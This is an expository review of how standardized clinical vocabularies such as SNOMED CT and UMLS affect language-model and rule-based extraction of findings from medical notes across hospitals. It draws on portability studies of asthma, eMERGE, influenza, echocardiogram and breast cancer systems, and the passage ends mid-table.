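# Standardized clinical vocabularies and the reliability of language models that extract findings across hospitals

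## How clinical vocabularies are used to extract findings from medical text

Clinical information extraction automatically converts free-text medical records into structured data that a computer can search and count. Doctors and nurses write much of what they know about a patient as prose, in discharge summaries, emergency notes and radiology reports, and they word the same finding in different ways. Difficulty breathing may appear as "SOB" in one hospital's notes, "short of breath" in another's and "dyspnoea" in a British clinic letter. A controlled vocabulary is an agreed list of clinical concepts, each with an identifier, a preferred name and usually several synonyms. A program can use it to assign all three wordings the same code.

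Developers have built extraction programs from hand-written rules and from statistical models trained on labelled notes. They now often use large language models, which are neural networks trained on very large amounts of text and able to follow instructions in plain language. Any of these programs can do well on notes from the hospital where it was developed and badly on notes from another. A shared vocabulary should prevent some of this drop in performance, but how much is unclear.

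An extraction system usually outputs a table. Hardman, Banks and colleagues (2026), in *SNOMED CT Entity Linking Challenge*, released labels for 272 discharge summaries in this form, with each row holding the note's identifier, the character positions where a phrase starts and ends, and a code. Researchers use such tables to screen patients for studies and to maintain disease registries. Chen, Maddali and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction*, call this work a costly bottleneck when people have to read the notes. Hospitals also want codes for billing. The notes are worth extracting from because, as *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models* points out, they contain medical data that diagnosis codes and laboratory results leave out.

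### Large vocabularies and short label lists

SNOMED CT, the largest international clinical vocabulary, has over 360,000 concepts arranged in a hierarchy. The US National Library of Medicine says its purpose is to index, store, retrieve and aggregate clinical information consistently. The Unified Medical Language System (UMLS) links vocabularies to one another through concept unique identifiers (CUIs). The National Library of Medicine (2026) counted about 3.53 million concepts from 195 source vocabularies in the 2026AA release. ICD-10, the tenth revision of the World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases, sorts diagnoses into categories for statistics, and American hospitals bill with a more detailed version called ICD-10-CM. LOINC covers tests and measurements, and its website compares a LOINC code to a question and a SNOMED CT code to a possible answer. RxNorm gives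 medicines normalized names and unique identifiers so that hospitals and pharmacies that use different drug names can exchange records, according to the National Library of Medicine. RadLex is a set of radiology terms that the Radiological Society of North America developed for reporting, research and data mining.

A label list is a short, closed set of answers from which an extraction system must choose, and is much smaller than a clinical vocabulary. Filchenko, Zub and colleagues, in *Bern sleep–wake Registry*, chose six conditions with 25 subcategories for their Swiss hospital records, whereas Hardman and colleagues let their labellers choose among about 219,000 SNOMED CT concepts. The short list is easier to learn and far easier to check, but it discards detail, and someone still has to decide what each label covers.

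That decision can be laborious. OpenSAFELY's *Symptoms*, a code list for research on English health records, contains 209 SNOMED CT codes for the single symptom "breathlessness". *CUI-Curate* describes the same task in the UMLS, where a researcher looking for heart failure has to gather chronic, congestive and left-sided heart failure into one concept set. So projects often use both a large vocabulary and a label list, with the codes grouped under the labels.

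### From a sentence to a code

*Leveraging Large Language Models to Extract and Translate Medical Information* (2026) reproduces an emergency note about a 54-year-old woman with asthma. Her main complaints include "short of breath", and the doctor then writes that she came in "for dyspnea" before using "short of breath" twice more. The note lists possible causes as "pe, ptx, pna", for pulmonary embolism, pneumothorax and pneumonia. A program needs four steps to identify the one symptom and three suspected diseases that any clinician would recognize.

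A system has to find the phrase that names a finding, a step researchers call named entity recognition. Matching letters is not enough. OpenCodelists, a site where British researchers share lists of codes, has a list for breathlessness called *XX Symptoms*. It includes "Sobbing respiration" and "Crying", apparently because someone searched for "sob", an abbreviation for "shortness of breath". Some evaluations don't test whether a system can find the phrases. *Clinical Term Normalization Using Learned Edit Patterns and Subconcept Matching* describes a 2019 competition in which competitors were given the position of every phrase in 100 discharge summaries. The organisers scored only the codes, so a high score is not evidence that a system can find the phrases by itself.

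The next step is to interpret abbreviations. Kugic, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *Processing of Short-Form Content in Clinical Narratives*, divide this into identifying a short form, listing its possible expansions and choosing the right one. One pattern they cite for identification matches two or more capital letters in a row, so it would catch "SOB" but miss "pe, ptx, pna" in the emergency note. SNOMED CT is of limited help here because SNOMED International's *General Naming Conventions* allow an abbreviation as a synonym only together with its expansion, as in "IBD - inflammatory bowel disease", with some exceptions. Developers therefore add abbreviation dictionaries. For a heart failure system at RWTH Aachen University, presented in *End-to-end pipeline for automated heart failure diagnosis*, the developers drew on three sources of English abbreviations. One of these has 3,758 abbreviations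 and 5,794 expansions, or about one and a half per abbreviation.

The abbreviation "MS" has at least four meanings. Kugic and colleagues list morphine sulfate, multiple sclerosis and mass spectrometry. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, put "MS" on its *Official “Do Not Use” List* because it can also mean magnesium sulfate. If a note reads "MS 4 mg IV for pain", the dose and the pain point to morphine, a drug that belongs in RxNorm. If another reads "MS since 2011, walks with a cane", the course over years points to multiple sclerosis, a disease. A program that picks the wrong expansion will still return a valid code, so checking that the code exists will not expose the error.

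Language models are better able than dictionaries to use such context, but they still make mistakes. *Errors in AI-Transformed Patient-Centered Mental Health Documentation Written by Psychiatrists* describes a model that rewrote "n3", the package size on a prescription for the antidepressant escitalopram, as three times a day.

The third step is to assign the phrase to a concept in the vocabulary, which is what people usually mean by mapping. The SNOMED CT code for dyspnoea is 267036007. *Multi-domain Clinical Natural Language Processing with MedCAT* (2020), which presents a tool for linking notes to SNOMED CT, uses this code under the name "Dyspnea (finding)", and Find-A-Code's *Dyspnea 267036007* shows it as an active code directly below "Difficulty breathing", 230145002. OpenCodelists' *Breathlessness codes* lists closely related concepts separately, including dyspnoea at rest, on mild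 exertion and when bending forward. In *A SNOMED CT Mapping Guideline for the Local Terms*, a Korean team tells its mapping staff to check a candidate's parents, children and siblings before accepting it, which is good advice but slow to follow.

Sometimes no single concept fits a phrase. In *CUILESS2016*, Osborne, Neu and colleagues (2018) went back to 5,397 mentions of disorders and let labellers combine several SNOMED CT concepts to express one phrase.

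Whether two wordings count as the same finding also depends on the vocabulary. In the UMLS, "dyspnea" and "shortness of breath" share the identifier C0013404. The table in DisGeNET, a database of diseases and genes, shows that ICD-10-CM divides this concept between R06.00 (unspecified dyspnea) and R06.02 (shortness of breath). Two hospitals that agreed to use the same billing codes could therefore still count the two wordings as different findings. *COVID-19 SignSym* (2020), a tool for extracting symptoms from notes, files "gasp" under C0013404 along with "sob" and "dyspnea", although SNOMED CT has a separate code for gasping for breath.

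The last step is to determine assertion status, which is whether the text describes the finding as present, absent or uncertain, or does not mention it. "Denies SOB" contains "SOB", so a program that stops at the third step will record a symptom the patient denies. SignSym avoids this by keeping the symptom's code and storing negation beside it as an attribute. SNOMED CT also has a ready-made code for the absence of this symptom, 161938003, "No breathlessness", which HealthAssure's *SNOMED CT Concept 161938003* (2026) breaks down into the finding "Dyspnea" and the context "Known absent".

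| Text in the note | Expanded phrase | SNOMED CT concept | Assertion status |
|---|---|---|---|
| "SOB" | shortness of breath | 267036007 Dyspnea | present |
| "short of breath" | short of breath | 267036007 Dyspnea | present |
| "dyspnoea" | dyspnoea | 267036007 Dyspnea | present |
| "denies SOB" | shortness of breath | 267036007 Dyspnea | absent (or the single code 161938003) |

Either method works, but mixing them causes problems. A search for 267036007 will count the denials at a hospital that stores negation separately, unless the search also checks the attribute, and will miss them at a hospital that uses the combined code. The labels of Hardman and colleagues have no column for assertion status, and their labellers chose only from body structures, procedures and clinical findings, which excludes "situations" such as 161938003.

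The emergency note contains a harder case. The doctor listed pulmonary embolism as a possible cause and then wrote that the scan for it was negative. The embolism is uncertain based on the first passage alone, but the two passages together indicate that it is absent.

### Measuring extraction and agreement

Precision is the share of extracted items that are correct, and recall is the share of true items that the system found. Medical papers call these positive predictive value and sensitivity. In *A Large Language Model Leaderboard for Clinical Note Entity Extraction*, Martin, Lee and colleagues (2026) used several open models to repeat a human chart review of patients at a Calgary hospital. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, had an average recall of 0.97 and an average precision of 0.4. It found nearly all the conditions in the chart review, but about six in ten of the conditions it reported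 were not in the review.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). For values of 0.97 and 0.4, F1 is about 0.57, well below the ordinary average of 0.69, because the harmonic mean is closer to the lower value. F1 does not show which of the two was low. This matters because low precision is less of a problem for someone screening patients for a study, who can discard false positives by hand, than for someone counting cases from the raw output.

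All these scores take a human answer as the truth. People do not always give the same answer, so careful teams have two people label each text independently; in the Bern registry two doctors did so and a third settled the disagreements. The simplest measure of annotator agreement is the percentage of texts on which the two gave the same label. It has a flaw, since two people who label at random will also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

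kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. If two doctors check 100 reports for the same finding, and both mark it present in 40 and absent in 40, they agree on 80%. In the other 20 reports, each doctor alone marks it present in 10. Each doctor therefore marks the finding present in 50 reports, so by chance both would mark it present in 25% of reports and absent in 25%, for a chance agreement of 50%. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60.

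For a rare finding, the doctors can agree on more reports than in the first example and still have a lower kappa. If both mark the finding present in 4 of 100 reports and absent in 90, and each marks it present in 3 reports that the other marks absent, they agree on 94%. But each doctor marks the finding present in only 7 reports, so chance agreement is 0.07 × 0.07 + 0.93 × 0.93, or about 0.87. Kappa is (0.94 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87), or about 0.54 when calculated from unrounded values. It is lower because almost all of their agreement is on reports in which neither saw the finding. They agree on 4 of the 10 reports that at least one of them marked present.

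This limits how well any system can score against such labels. If a program learned to copy one of these doctors exactly and was tested against the other's labels, it would find 4 of 7 cases and raise 3 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.57. Labellers can also differ in many more ways when they choose among several hundred thousand concepts than when they mark a finding present or absent, and SNOMED CT coders do often disagree.

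### Five reasons a system can fail at a new hospital

A system can lose accuracy at a new hospital because staff use new words for a known finding, the notes contain findings it has not seen before, the labellers follow different conventions, the notes are structured differently, or the patients are different. These causes are ordered from what a vocabulary can fix to what it cannot, but the ordering is a working hypothesis, not an established classification. If it is right, coding the text should recover accuracy lost to wording but little of the accuracy lost to note structure or patient differences. Moving systems between real hospitals would test this prediction.

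Clinical vocabularies are meant to handle new wording for a finding by mapping it to a standard code. *Identifying clinical features in primary care electronic health record studies* describes a British code list for shortness of breath that had to allow for "puffed" and "winded" as well as the medical terms. A system that reasons over codes can treat these words alike, provided that the mapping step recognises them. It is least likely to recognise local abbreviations. Kugic and colleagues note that staff invent many of these on the spot and use them only within one institution, and no international vocabulary can list those.

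A vocabulary helps only partly with a disease that never occurred in the system's training notes. It supplies a code, a name and a place in the hierarchy for the disease, whereas a label list would have no entry for it. But it does not supply examples of how doctors write about the disease. Only about 7,000 of the 219,000 concepts available to Hardman and colleagues' labellers appear in their 272 notes, so a system trained on those notes would have no examples of the rest.

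Labelling conventions differ even between people who use the same codes. OpenSAFELY's breathlessness list leaves out tachypnoea (rapid breathing) because it suggests a faster rate and not necessarily a struggle for breath. The OpenCodelists list for breathlessness includes it. A system that matched one list perfectly would score badly against the other. *Robust Benchmarking for Machine Learning of Clinical Entity Extraction* (2020) gives a subtler example. Labellers often have to mark "problems", but a third heart sound is normal in a child or an athlete and can be a sign of disease in an older patient. A vocabulary settles some of these disagreements by fixing what each code means, but labellers still need an annotation guideline, the written rules on what to mark and how, to decide which phrases to code.

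Clinical vocabularies do not standardize the structure of notes. The word "asthma" refers to the patient under the heading "Past medical history" and to a relative under "Family history", but the code for asthma is the same in both cases. If a system learned to rely on those headings, it will make errors on notes from a hospital that doesn't use them. Templates and copied text cause similar errors, since a finding from last year can reappear word for word in today's note.

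A system's precision can fall at a new hospital because the finding is less common there, even if the system's error rates stay the same. Suppose a system finds 90% of true cases and raises a false alarm on 5% of the other reports. At a specialist centre where 500 of 1,000 reports contain the finding, it returns 450 correct cases and 25 false ones, a precision of 0.95. At a general hospital where 50 of 1,000 reports contain it, the same system returns 45 correct cases and about 48 false ones, a precision of 0.49. The drop would be just as large even if every phrase in both hospitals' notes were coded correctly.

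## Rule-based systems moved between hospitals: asthma and the eMERGE phenotypes

Before large language models, developers of extraction systems mostly wrote rules by hand. They listed the words a program should look for, the patterns that link a phrase to the number beside it, and the combinations of phrases that indicate a disease. These systems were seldom used outside the hospital where their developers worked. In 2006, *Extracting principal diagnosis, co-morbidity and smoking status for asthma research* noted that few institutions had adapted a system from an unrelated one, partly because developers tailored their programs to local document formats.

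Between 2017 and 2023, several groups published studies of how rule-based systems performed when moved between hospitals. The technology is now old, but the studies are still useful for finding the causes of failures. A hand-written rule either matches a text or it doesn't, so the researchers could trace many failures to a particular heading or punctuation mark.

### An asthma algorithm in two health systems

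Sunghwan Sohn and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota published one of these studies in 2018. Their algorithm checks a child's records against fixed research criteria for asthma. Seol, Sohn and colleagues (2019) list the criteria in *Early Identification of Childhood Asthma*. A child has definite asthma if a physician has diagnosed it, or if the notes document (1) cough, wheezing or breathlessness in certain combinations; (2) symptoms that come and go; and (3) at least two supporting facts, such as hay fever or a good response to a drug that opens the airways. A child who meets only the first two conditions has probable asthma.

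The program searches each note for phrases relevant to the criteria and combines the findings across all of the child's notes. Its rules check assertion status and exclude findings in relatives. Some rules apply only within certain sections of a note, such as the diagnosis (Wi, Pongdee and colleagues, 2025, *Application of a natural language processing algorithm to early asthma ascertainment*).

Sohn's team took the algorithm to Sanford Children's Hospital, which is in another state and used a different record system. They compared the records of 298 children from each place. To measure how far the wording differed, they calculated a similarity score between the two sets of notes. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Cross-institutional Evaluation on Breast Cancer Phenotyping NLP Algorithms*, cite Sohn's study for this method and give the calculation. Each word gets a weight that rises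 with its frequency within a note and falls with the number of notes that contain it. Averaging the weights over all notes gives one list of numbers per hospital, a and b, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

Two hospitals that used the same words in the same proportions would score 1, and two with no words in common would score 0. Mayo and Sanford scored 0.669 on words, 0.944 on the topics of their notes and 0.971 on asthma-related concepts. So the doctors at the two hospitals recorded much the same things about asthma in rather different words, which is what a controlled vocabulary is meant for. The hospitals also differed in which types of note held the asthma information.

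The algorithm had an F1 of 0.937 at Mayo. The first version the team ran at Sanford had an F1 of 0.813, which rose to 0.908 after they refined it for Sanford's notes. Local adaptation recovered about three quarters of the loss.

Later papers give conflicting accounts of this result because they describe different stages. Zhou and colleagues write that performance "dropped significantly" at the second hospital, which fits the first version. Seol and colleagues write that the team demonstrated portability, with a positive predictive value (precision) of 89% and a negative predictive value of 97%. Both percentages come from a companion paper, *Natural Language Processing for Asthma Ascertainment in Different Practice Settings* (2018), and describe the algorithm after adaptation. The developers used 298 Sanford children to adapt it and tested it on another 297. It identified 74 children with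 asthma and the human reviewer identified 72, with 66 in common. Those counts give an F1 of about 0.90, close to the refined algorithm's score in Sohn's study. Without a few hundred reviewed local records, the Mayo algorithm would probably score nearer 0.81 at a new hospital.

Sohn's team concluded that the system transferred successfully, after proper adjustment, because the two hospitals' notes were so similar in meaning. That is plausible, but this similarity did not prevent the initial loss in performance, and the scores do not show how much of that loss came from differences in wording and how much from differences in note types.

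After Mayo replaced its record system with one from Epic in 2018, the developers had to readjust their own algorithm, even though the hospital, the asthma criteria and the concepts behind them had not changed. Wi and colleagues adjusted it on 152 children's records and tested the final version on another 151, where it identified 97% of the children with asthma and correctly ruled out asthma in 98% of the rest.

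Wi and colleagues also ran the algorithm on the records of 1,898 adults. It agreed with human chart review at a kappa of 0.91, but this figure is probably too high. When the two disagreed, specialists rechecked the case and corrected the human label if they thought it wrong. Nobody rechecked the cases where the two agreed, so the review could only raise the agreement.

### Six disease algorithms in the eMERGE network

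Sohn's study covered one disease and two hospitals. A broader trial came from the Electronic Medical Records and Genomics (eMERGE) Network, which the US National Human Genome Research Institute set up in 2007 to combine genetic research with hospital records. Its researchers need to find patients with a given disease, and they call the programs that do this computable phenotypes. In a one-year pilot in 2019 and 2020, a group from nine sites added text processing to six existing algorithms. *Evaluation of the portability of computable phenotypes with natural language processing* (Pacheco, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2023) reports the results.

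Four of the six used cTAKES or MetaMap, programs that look up phrases from clinical text in the UMLS and return concept identifiers. The other two used regular expressions, patterns that match strings of characters. For each disease, a lead site built the new version and checked it against patients' charts, and then at least one other site validated it.

| Disease or trait | Main text tools | Precision, before → after | Recall, before → after |
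|---|---|---|---|
| Chronic rhinosinusitis | cTAKES | 76% → 78–83% | 97% → 100% |
| Electrocardiogram traits | regular expressions | 80–100% for cases (after only) | not calculated |
| Systemic lupus erythematosus | MetaMap, regular expressions | 99% → 96% | 79% → 91% |
| Asthma/COPD overlap | regular expressions, machine learning | 90% → 91% | 38% → 54% |
| Familial hypercholesterolemia | cTAKES | 96–98% → 74–96% | not calculated |
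| Atopic dermatitis | cTAKES, regular expressions, machine learning | 73–79% → 72–84% | 51–54% → 63–75% |

The ranges cover several validation sites or several subtypes of a disease. All the "after" figures come from algorithms that the lead and validation sites had adjusted together until they were satisfied with the accuracy. These figures are comparable to Sohn's 0.908, not his 0.813, so the pilot cannot show how much accuracy a site would lose by running another site's algorithm unchanged.

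Pacheco and colleagues write that precision and recall held steady or improved for every algorithm except the one for lupus, an autoimmune disease. But the lupus result was good for the network's purpose, which was to find as many true cases as possible for genetic studies. Out of 100 patients with lupus, the old algorithm would find 79 and add about one false case, while the new one would find 91 and add about four.

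Precision for familial hypercholesterolemia, an inherited form of high cholesterol, fell from 96–98% to 74–96%, even though the developers had added text processing to the algorithm specifically to improve precision. The negative predictive value also decreased. The table therefore contradicts the statement that lupus was the only exception.

Recall improved most for the overlap between asthma and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), but the algorithm did worse at the validation site. Pacheco and colleagues suspect the cause was the way its machine-learning model used feature counts. The same patient will have higher counts at a hospital where doctors write more notes or copy old text into new ones. Mapping every mention to the correct concept would not fix this. Some of the difference in scores may also come from the reviewers who produced the human reference. At the lead site,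 two lung specialists reviewed charts and a third settled disagreements, while at the validation site, one professional abstractor without clinical training reviewed them and could consult a physician.

Pacheco and colleagues found no association between the use of UMLS tools and the differences in the algorithms' performance between hospitals. cTAKES appears in an algorithm that improved (rhinosinusitis), one that got worse (hypercholesterolemia) and one with mixed results (atopic dermatitis). The pilot provides no evidence that the tools help, but six algorithms for six different diseases are too few to rule out a benefit.

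Sharing the finished algorithms did save time. Lead sites took six months or more to develop and validate an algorithm, while other sites needed only weeks to install and run it. The electrocardiogram algorithm took 11 months to develop and validate and one to three weeks to implement. Sites estimated these times from memory near the end of the project, so the figures are rough, but the gap is too wide for errors in recall to explain. However, the implementing sites did not necessarily check an algorithm's accuracy on their own patients, and such checks took up much of the lead sites' time.

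### Document types and section headings

Pacheco and colleagues concluded that performance varied mainly because clinical documents differ between hospitals. They based this on a survey of the sites, meetings and emails, which two of them sorted into themes. The conclusion is the considered opinion of people who did the work, who did not measure how much each cause reduced accuracy.

Many of the sites' problems arose before the program processed any text. An algorithm might call for "radiology notes", but hospitals had no ready-made grouping of their documents into types such as imaging and pathology, so staff had to match local document types to the algorithm's by hand. They had the same trouble with medical specialties and with sections inside notes. At one site many of the dermatology records were on paper, so the algorithm for atopic dermatitis missed patients whose skin disease a doctor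 had documented. Some sites' notes included general educational material for patients, which also reduced accuracy.

Templates vary even for a single kind of fact. *Quality assessment of functional status documentation in EHRs across different healthcare institutions* compares how three institutions recorded patients' ability to manage daily activities. Two relied heavily on standard questionnaires and the third did not. The text around the questionnaires had little overlap.

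Controlled vocabularies could also cover document types. LOINC, the vocabulary for tests and measurements, includes a Document Ontology that gives standard names to kinds of clinical document. If every hospital labelled its notes with these names, an algorithm could find radiology reports the same way at each one. Pacheco and colleagues thought this would reduce inconsistency but judged it impractical, because hospitals had no clear criteria for choosing a standard and adopting one would be costly, slow and hard to reverse. They added that hospitals with identical document names would still have different templates, documentation habits and spelling mistakes. They advised starting with partly structured text such as problem lists and medication lists.

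Others had tried to standardize the sections within clinical documents. In *Development and evaluation of a clinical note section header terminology*, Denny, Miller and colleagues built a hierarchy of 1,109 section concepts, with 4,332 synonyms and links to LOINC. The notes physicians used to evaluate it had a median of 54 sections each, so a program could misread many headings in a single note.

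An earlier study of influenza shows how much difference one such mistake can make. In *The effects of natural language processing on cross-institutional portability*, Ferraro, Ye and colleagues (2017) had two teams, one at Intermountain Healthcare in Utah and one at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, each build a program to extract 70 findings related to influenza from emergency notes. Both teams used the same underlying software, which included a component for mapping text to UMLS concepts, but neither saw the other's notes or rules. The researchers then tested each program on 200 new notes from each health system.

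| Program | Recall in Utah | Precision in Utah | Recall in Pittsburgh | Precision in Pittsburgh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built in Utah | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Built in Pittsburgh | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.80 |

The Pittsburgh program, which ignored section headings and processed all the text, lost a little recall when it moved, while the Utah program lost a lot. The Utah team had written rules that recognized about 150 variants of headings to identify the sections of a note. These rules recognized none of the 15 types of heading in the Pittsburgh notes, so the program skipped large stretches of relevant text. Its precision did not suffer, because the skipped text could not produce false findings.

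The two health systems also used significantly different words for 49 of the 70 findings. One doctor might write that a child with laboured breathing "was using his accessory muscles", while another might describe the chest wall drawing in below the ribs. Both programs faced these differences, but only the one that depended on headings lost much recall. This is the best evidence in these studies that differences in note structure can hurt performance more than differences in vocabulary. The comparison isn't clean, because the Utah rules also required particular words around a finding, which makes such rules more sensitive to local phrasing, while many Pittsburgh rules looked for the bare term. Zhou and colleagues cite a similar lesson from a program that looked for family history of pancreatic cancer at two institutions. That program transferred as long as its rules stayed simple and developers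 could update them.

Poor labels probably don't explain the difference. Four nurses trained with a common annotation guideline labelled the test notes. On the notes that two of them labelled, their agreement was 0.81 at both health systems by Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two labellers.

Ferraro and colleagues also fed the extracted findings into a statistical model that estimated whether each patient had influenza. They scored the model by the probability that it would rank a random influenza patient above a random patient without influenza, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On Utah patients the score was 0.93 with either program. On Pittsburgh patients it was 0.95 with the local program and 0.84 with the one from Utah. A diagnosis that draws on dozens of findings can stay accurate when some are lost, but the Utah program lost enough of them in Pittsburgh to lower the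 score.

The researchers suggested that mapping text to UMLS concepts might help such programs move between hospitals, but they cautioned that in related work at Intermountain, a dictionary that MetaMap depends on covered only 48.7% of the vocabulary in the ten most common types of note. Mapping also would not have helped the Utah program with the headings.

### Punctuation, tables and missing terms

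Programs that read echocardiogram reports, which describe ultrasound scans of the heart, should be easier to move between hospitals than programs that read emergency notes, because cardiologists everywhere measure the same things. In *Evaluating the Portability of an NLP System for Processing Echocardiograms*, Adekkanattu, Jiang and colleagues (2019) tested EchoExtractor, which the US Department of Veterans Affairs had developed on documents from thousands of places of care. They deliberately ran it unchanged on reports from Weill Cornell Medicine, the Mayo Clinic and Northwestern Medicine, and on reports in MIMIC, the public collection of intensive-care records from Boston. The eMERGE pilot did not measure how well a system transfers without changes.

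Of the 24 measurements and findings examined, only four had an F1 of at least 0.90 at all three medical centres. Three were leaking heart valves, and the fourth was the size of the left atrium.

EchoExtractor's recall for the ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat, was 99% at Cornell, 97% at Northwestern and 91% on MIMIC, but 55% at Mayo. Many Mayo reports had a semicolon between the name and the number, as in "ejection fraction; 65 %", and the program's patterns did not allow for one. The semicolon accounted for roughly half of the missed values, so fixing it alone would have raised recall to a little under 80%. A standardized vocabulary would not have prevented these misses, because the reports already used the ordinary medical term, spelled out in full.

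Tables caused errors of the opposite kind. Cornell's reports list each measurement beside its normal range. When nobody had measured the mitral valve's opening, the row held only the range, "> 3 cm2". EchoExtractor recorded that as the patient's result, so a downstream user would have seen a plausible number with the correct label. The system's precision for this item was 6%.

Mayo's doctors also often used the phrase "sclerosis without stenosis", meaning a thickened valve that has not narrowed. EchoExtractor should have recorded that stenosis was absent, but its patterns did not match the phrase. These errors of assertion status accounted for 58% of the mitral stenosis findings it missed at Mayo and 47% of the aortic stenosis findings, counting statements that the condition was absent as findings.

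A better vocabulary would have prevented other errors. Cornell's reports call one measurement "peak aortic gradient", which was not in EchoExtractor's dictionary, so the program missed it every time. Northwestern's tables use "LV Size-end systole" where the program expected either the full name or the abbreviation "LVESD". Adekkanattu and colleagues judged that adding each site's terms to the dictionary would significantly improve several results. Someone would still have to collect those terms at each hospital.

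The scores may be somewhat inflated. At each site, reviewers built the reference by comparing EchoExtractor's output with the reports, so they knew the program's answer before making their own judgment. At Cornell, and again for MIMIC, one person did all of this work, so there is no measure of how often a second reader would have agreed. These weaknesses matter more for items such as the size of the left ventricle, which reports often describe in words like "mildly dilated", than for the semicolon or the empty table rows, where the correct answer is plain on the page.

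## Models trained on one hospital's notes: breast cancer records at Minnesota and Mayo

A model trained on labelled notes is harder to repair than a set of hand-written rules. It learns which words, in which contexts, tend to express a finding, but it also learns the training hospital's writing habits. Developers can't correct those habits by editing a line of code, so they usually adapt the model by fine-tuning it (training it further on labelled examples from the new hospital).

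Zhou and colleagues tested this in 2023 on breast cancer records from the University of Minnesota and the Mayo Clinic. They labelled 200 documents from Minnesota and 161 from Mayo, marking every phrase that gives one of eight facts about a tumour: its size, its site, the side of the body, the grade, the stage, the histological type (the kind of cancer seen under the microscope), which receptors the laboratory tested for, and the result.

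They then trained three kinds of model to find those phrases. The first was a conditional random field, a statistical model that labels each word using the word's features and the labels of nearby words. The second was a bidirectional LSTM, a neural network that processes a sentence in both directions. The third and newest was CancerBERT, which is based on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018.

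Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021) developed CancerBERT at Minnesota. They started from a version of BERT already trained on medical abstracts and MIMIC notes, continued its training on 5.8 million unlabelled notes and pathology reports from Minnesota, and then fine-tuned it on labelled text. The second step gave the model an advantage on Minnesota's records even before fine-tuning.

CancerBERT scored highest of the three kinds of model at both hospitals. Zhou and colleagues also fine-tuned a CancerBERT model developed at one hospital on notes from the other, and it had a micro-F1 (an F1 pooled over the mentions in all categories) of 0.925. A model developed on local data scored slightly higher, at 0.932, so adding the first hospital's labels did not produce a better model than local labels alone.

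### One guideline, two hospitals' wording

Labellers at both hospitals followed the same annotation guideline, which removes most of the errors that differing labelling conventions would add to the comparison. In an example from the CancerBERT paper, a sentence gives a tumour as "2 cm in length and 1 cm in width", and the correct answer is that whole phrase. CancerBERT returned only "2 cm in length", which is an error under exact-match scoring. If Mayo's labellers had treated length and width as two separate sizes, a model trained at Minnesota would have lost points at Mayo for following Minnesota's convention, however well it handled Mayo's prose.

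The guideline does not affect what clinicians write. One Minnesota report gives "Histologic grade: 1 of 3" and another has "Nottingham grade 2 lesions", and both are correct ways to state a grade. The guideline also does not control the layout of the notes, the amount of copied text or the mix of patients.

The guideline may also have suited Minnesota's notes better than Mayo's, since the Minnesota team wrote it after collecting the ways their own reports described each finding. Cohen's kappa between labellers was 0.91 at Minnesota and 0.80 at Mayo. Mayo's notes may have contained descriptions that the guideline did not anticipate, although less practised labellers could also explain the gap. Because the Mayo labels are less consistent, a model would probably score somewhat lower there even if the notes were equally easy.

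### Findings with few wordings and findings with many

Clinicians can express some of the eight categories in many more ways than others. The table gives counts from the labelled Minnesota notes and the best CancerBERT version's exact-match F1 on held-out Minnesota notes.

| Category | Minnesota wording | Mentions | Distinct wordings | F1 at Minnesota |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side of the body | "Right breast" | 1,192 | 4 | 0.953 |
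| Receptor type | "Estrogen receptor" | 1,673 | 29 | 0.982 |
| Receptor status | "amplified" | 436 | 14 | 0.891 |
| Grade | "Nottingham grade 2" | 271 | 15 | 0.915 |
| Stage | "pT4 NX MX" | 173 | 38 | 0.898 |
| Histological type | "ductal carcinoma in situ" | 1,070 | 95 | 0.862 |
| Tumour site | "12 o'clock position" | 329 | 173 | 0.727 |
| Tumour size | "1.0 x 0.5 x 0.7 cm" | 540 | 305 | 0.781 |

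Even when tested at the hospital where they were trained, the models did worst on the two categories in which more than half of all mentions were worded uniquely. The 2023 study found that models also did better at the other hospital when the phrases they had to find were similar at both. This suggests that they should transfer well for the side of the body and the receptors, and that their accuracy should drop most for tumour site and size.

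Zhou and colleagues also found that the target phrases were more alike across the two hospitals than the notes as a whole, as Sohn's team had found for asthma at Mayo and Sanford. For breast cancer, this is because pathologists already share a staging system, in which "pT4" means the same thing everywhere, and a short list of names for receptors and tumour types. These conventions already standardize much of the wording, as a controlled vocabulary would. SNOMED CT could add little for "left" and "right", and it could not list the possible tumour sizes, since those are measurements.

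That shared language may explain why an older and simpler model also transferred well. *Do neural information extraction algorithms generalize across institutions?* describes a neural network that extracts nine attributes from breast pathology reports, using a set of 24,881 reports from seven hospitals. After training on reports from one hospital, it reached a cross-institutional accuracy of 93.87%. This figure is not comparable with CancerBERT's F1 score, because accuracy counts each correct "absent" and so tends to be higher than F1 when many reports lack a finding.

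The CancerBERT developers tried to help BERT with unfamiliar words by adding 397 cancer words, chosen by a researcher with clinical training, to its vocabulary. This vocabulary is a fixed list of word pieces, with no concepts or codes. "HER2", the name of a receptor gene, was missing from the list, so BERT split it into "HER" and "2". The additions raised the share of labelled words on the list from 42% to 64%, but micro-F1 rose only from 0.903 to 0.909. The score for cancer stage rose more, from 0.870 to 0.898. Stage had been the category with the lowest coverage, and the share of its words on the list rose from 21% to 90%. BERT can evidently work out most unfamiliar terms from their pieces and context, so a better word list helps less.

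### Whether larger models lose less

BERT has roughly a hundred million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, while Meta's LLaMA models have billions. Hu, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *Information Extraction from Clinical Notes*, fine-tuned both kinds of model on 1,413 documents, of which 1,292 came from UT Physicians, a medical practice in Texas. The rest were 96 sample transcriptions and 25 documents from MIMIC. They kept 50 notes from i2b2, an older research collection, out of training to represent a new institution.

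The models had two tasks. The first was to mark medical problems, tests, drugs and other treatments. In the second, the researchers marked one of these in a sentence and the model had to find its modifiers, such as a negation, a dose, a body site or a sign of doubt. These modifiers include much of what determines assertion status.

| Model (billions of parameters) | Findings: Texas → i2b2 | Drop | Modifiers: Texas → i2b2 | Drop |
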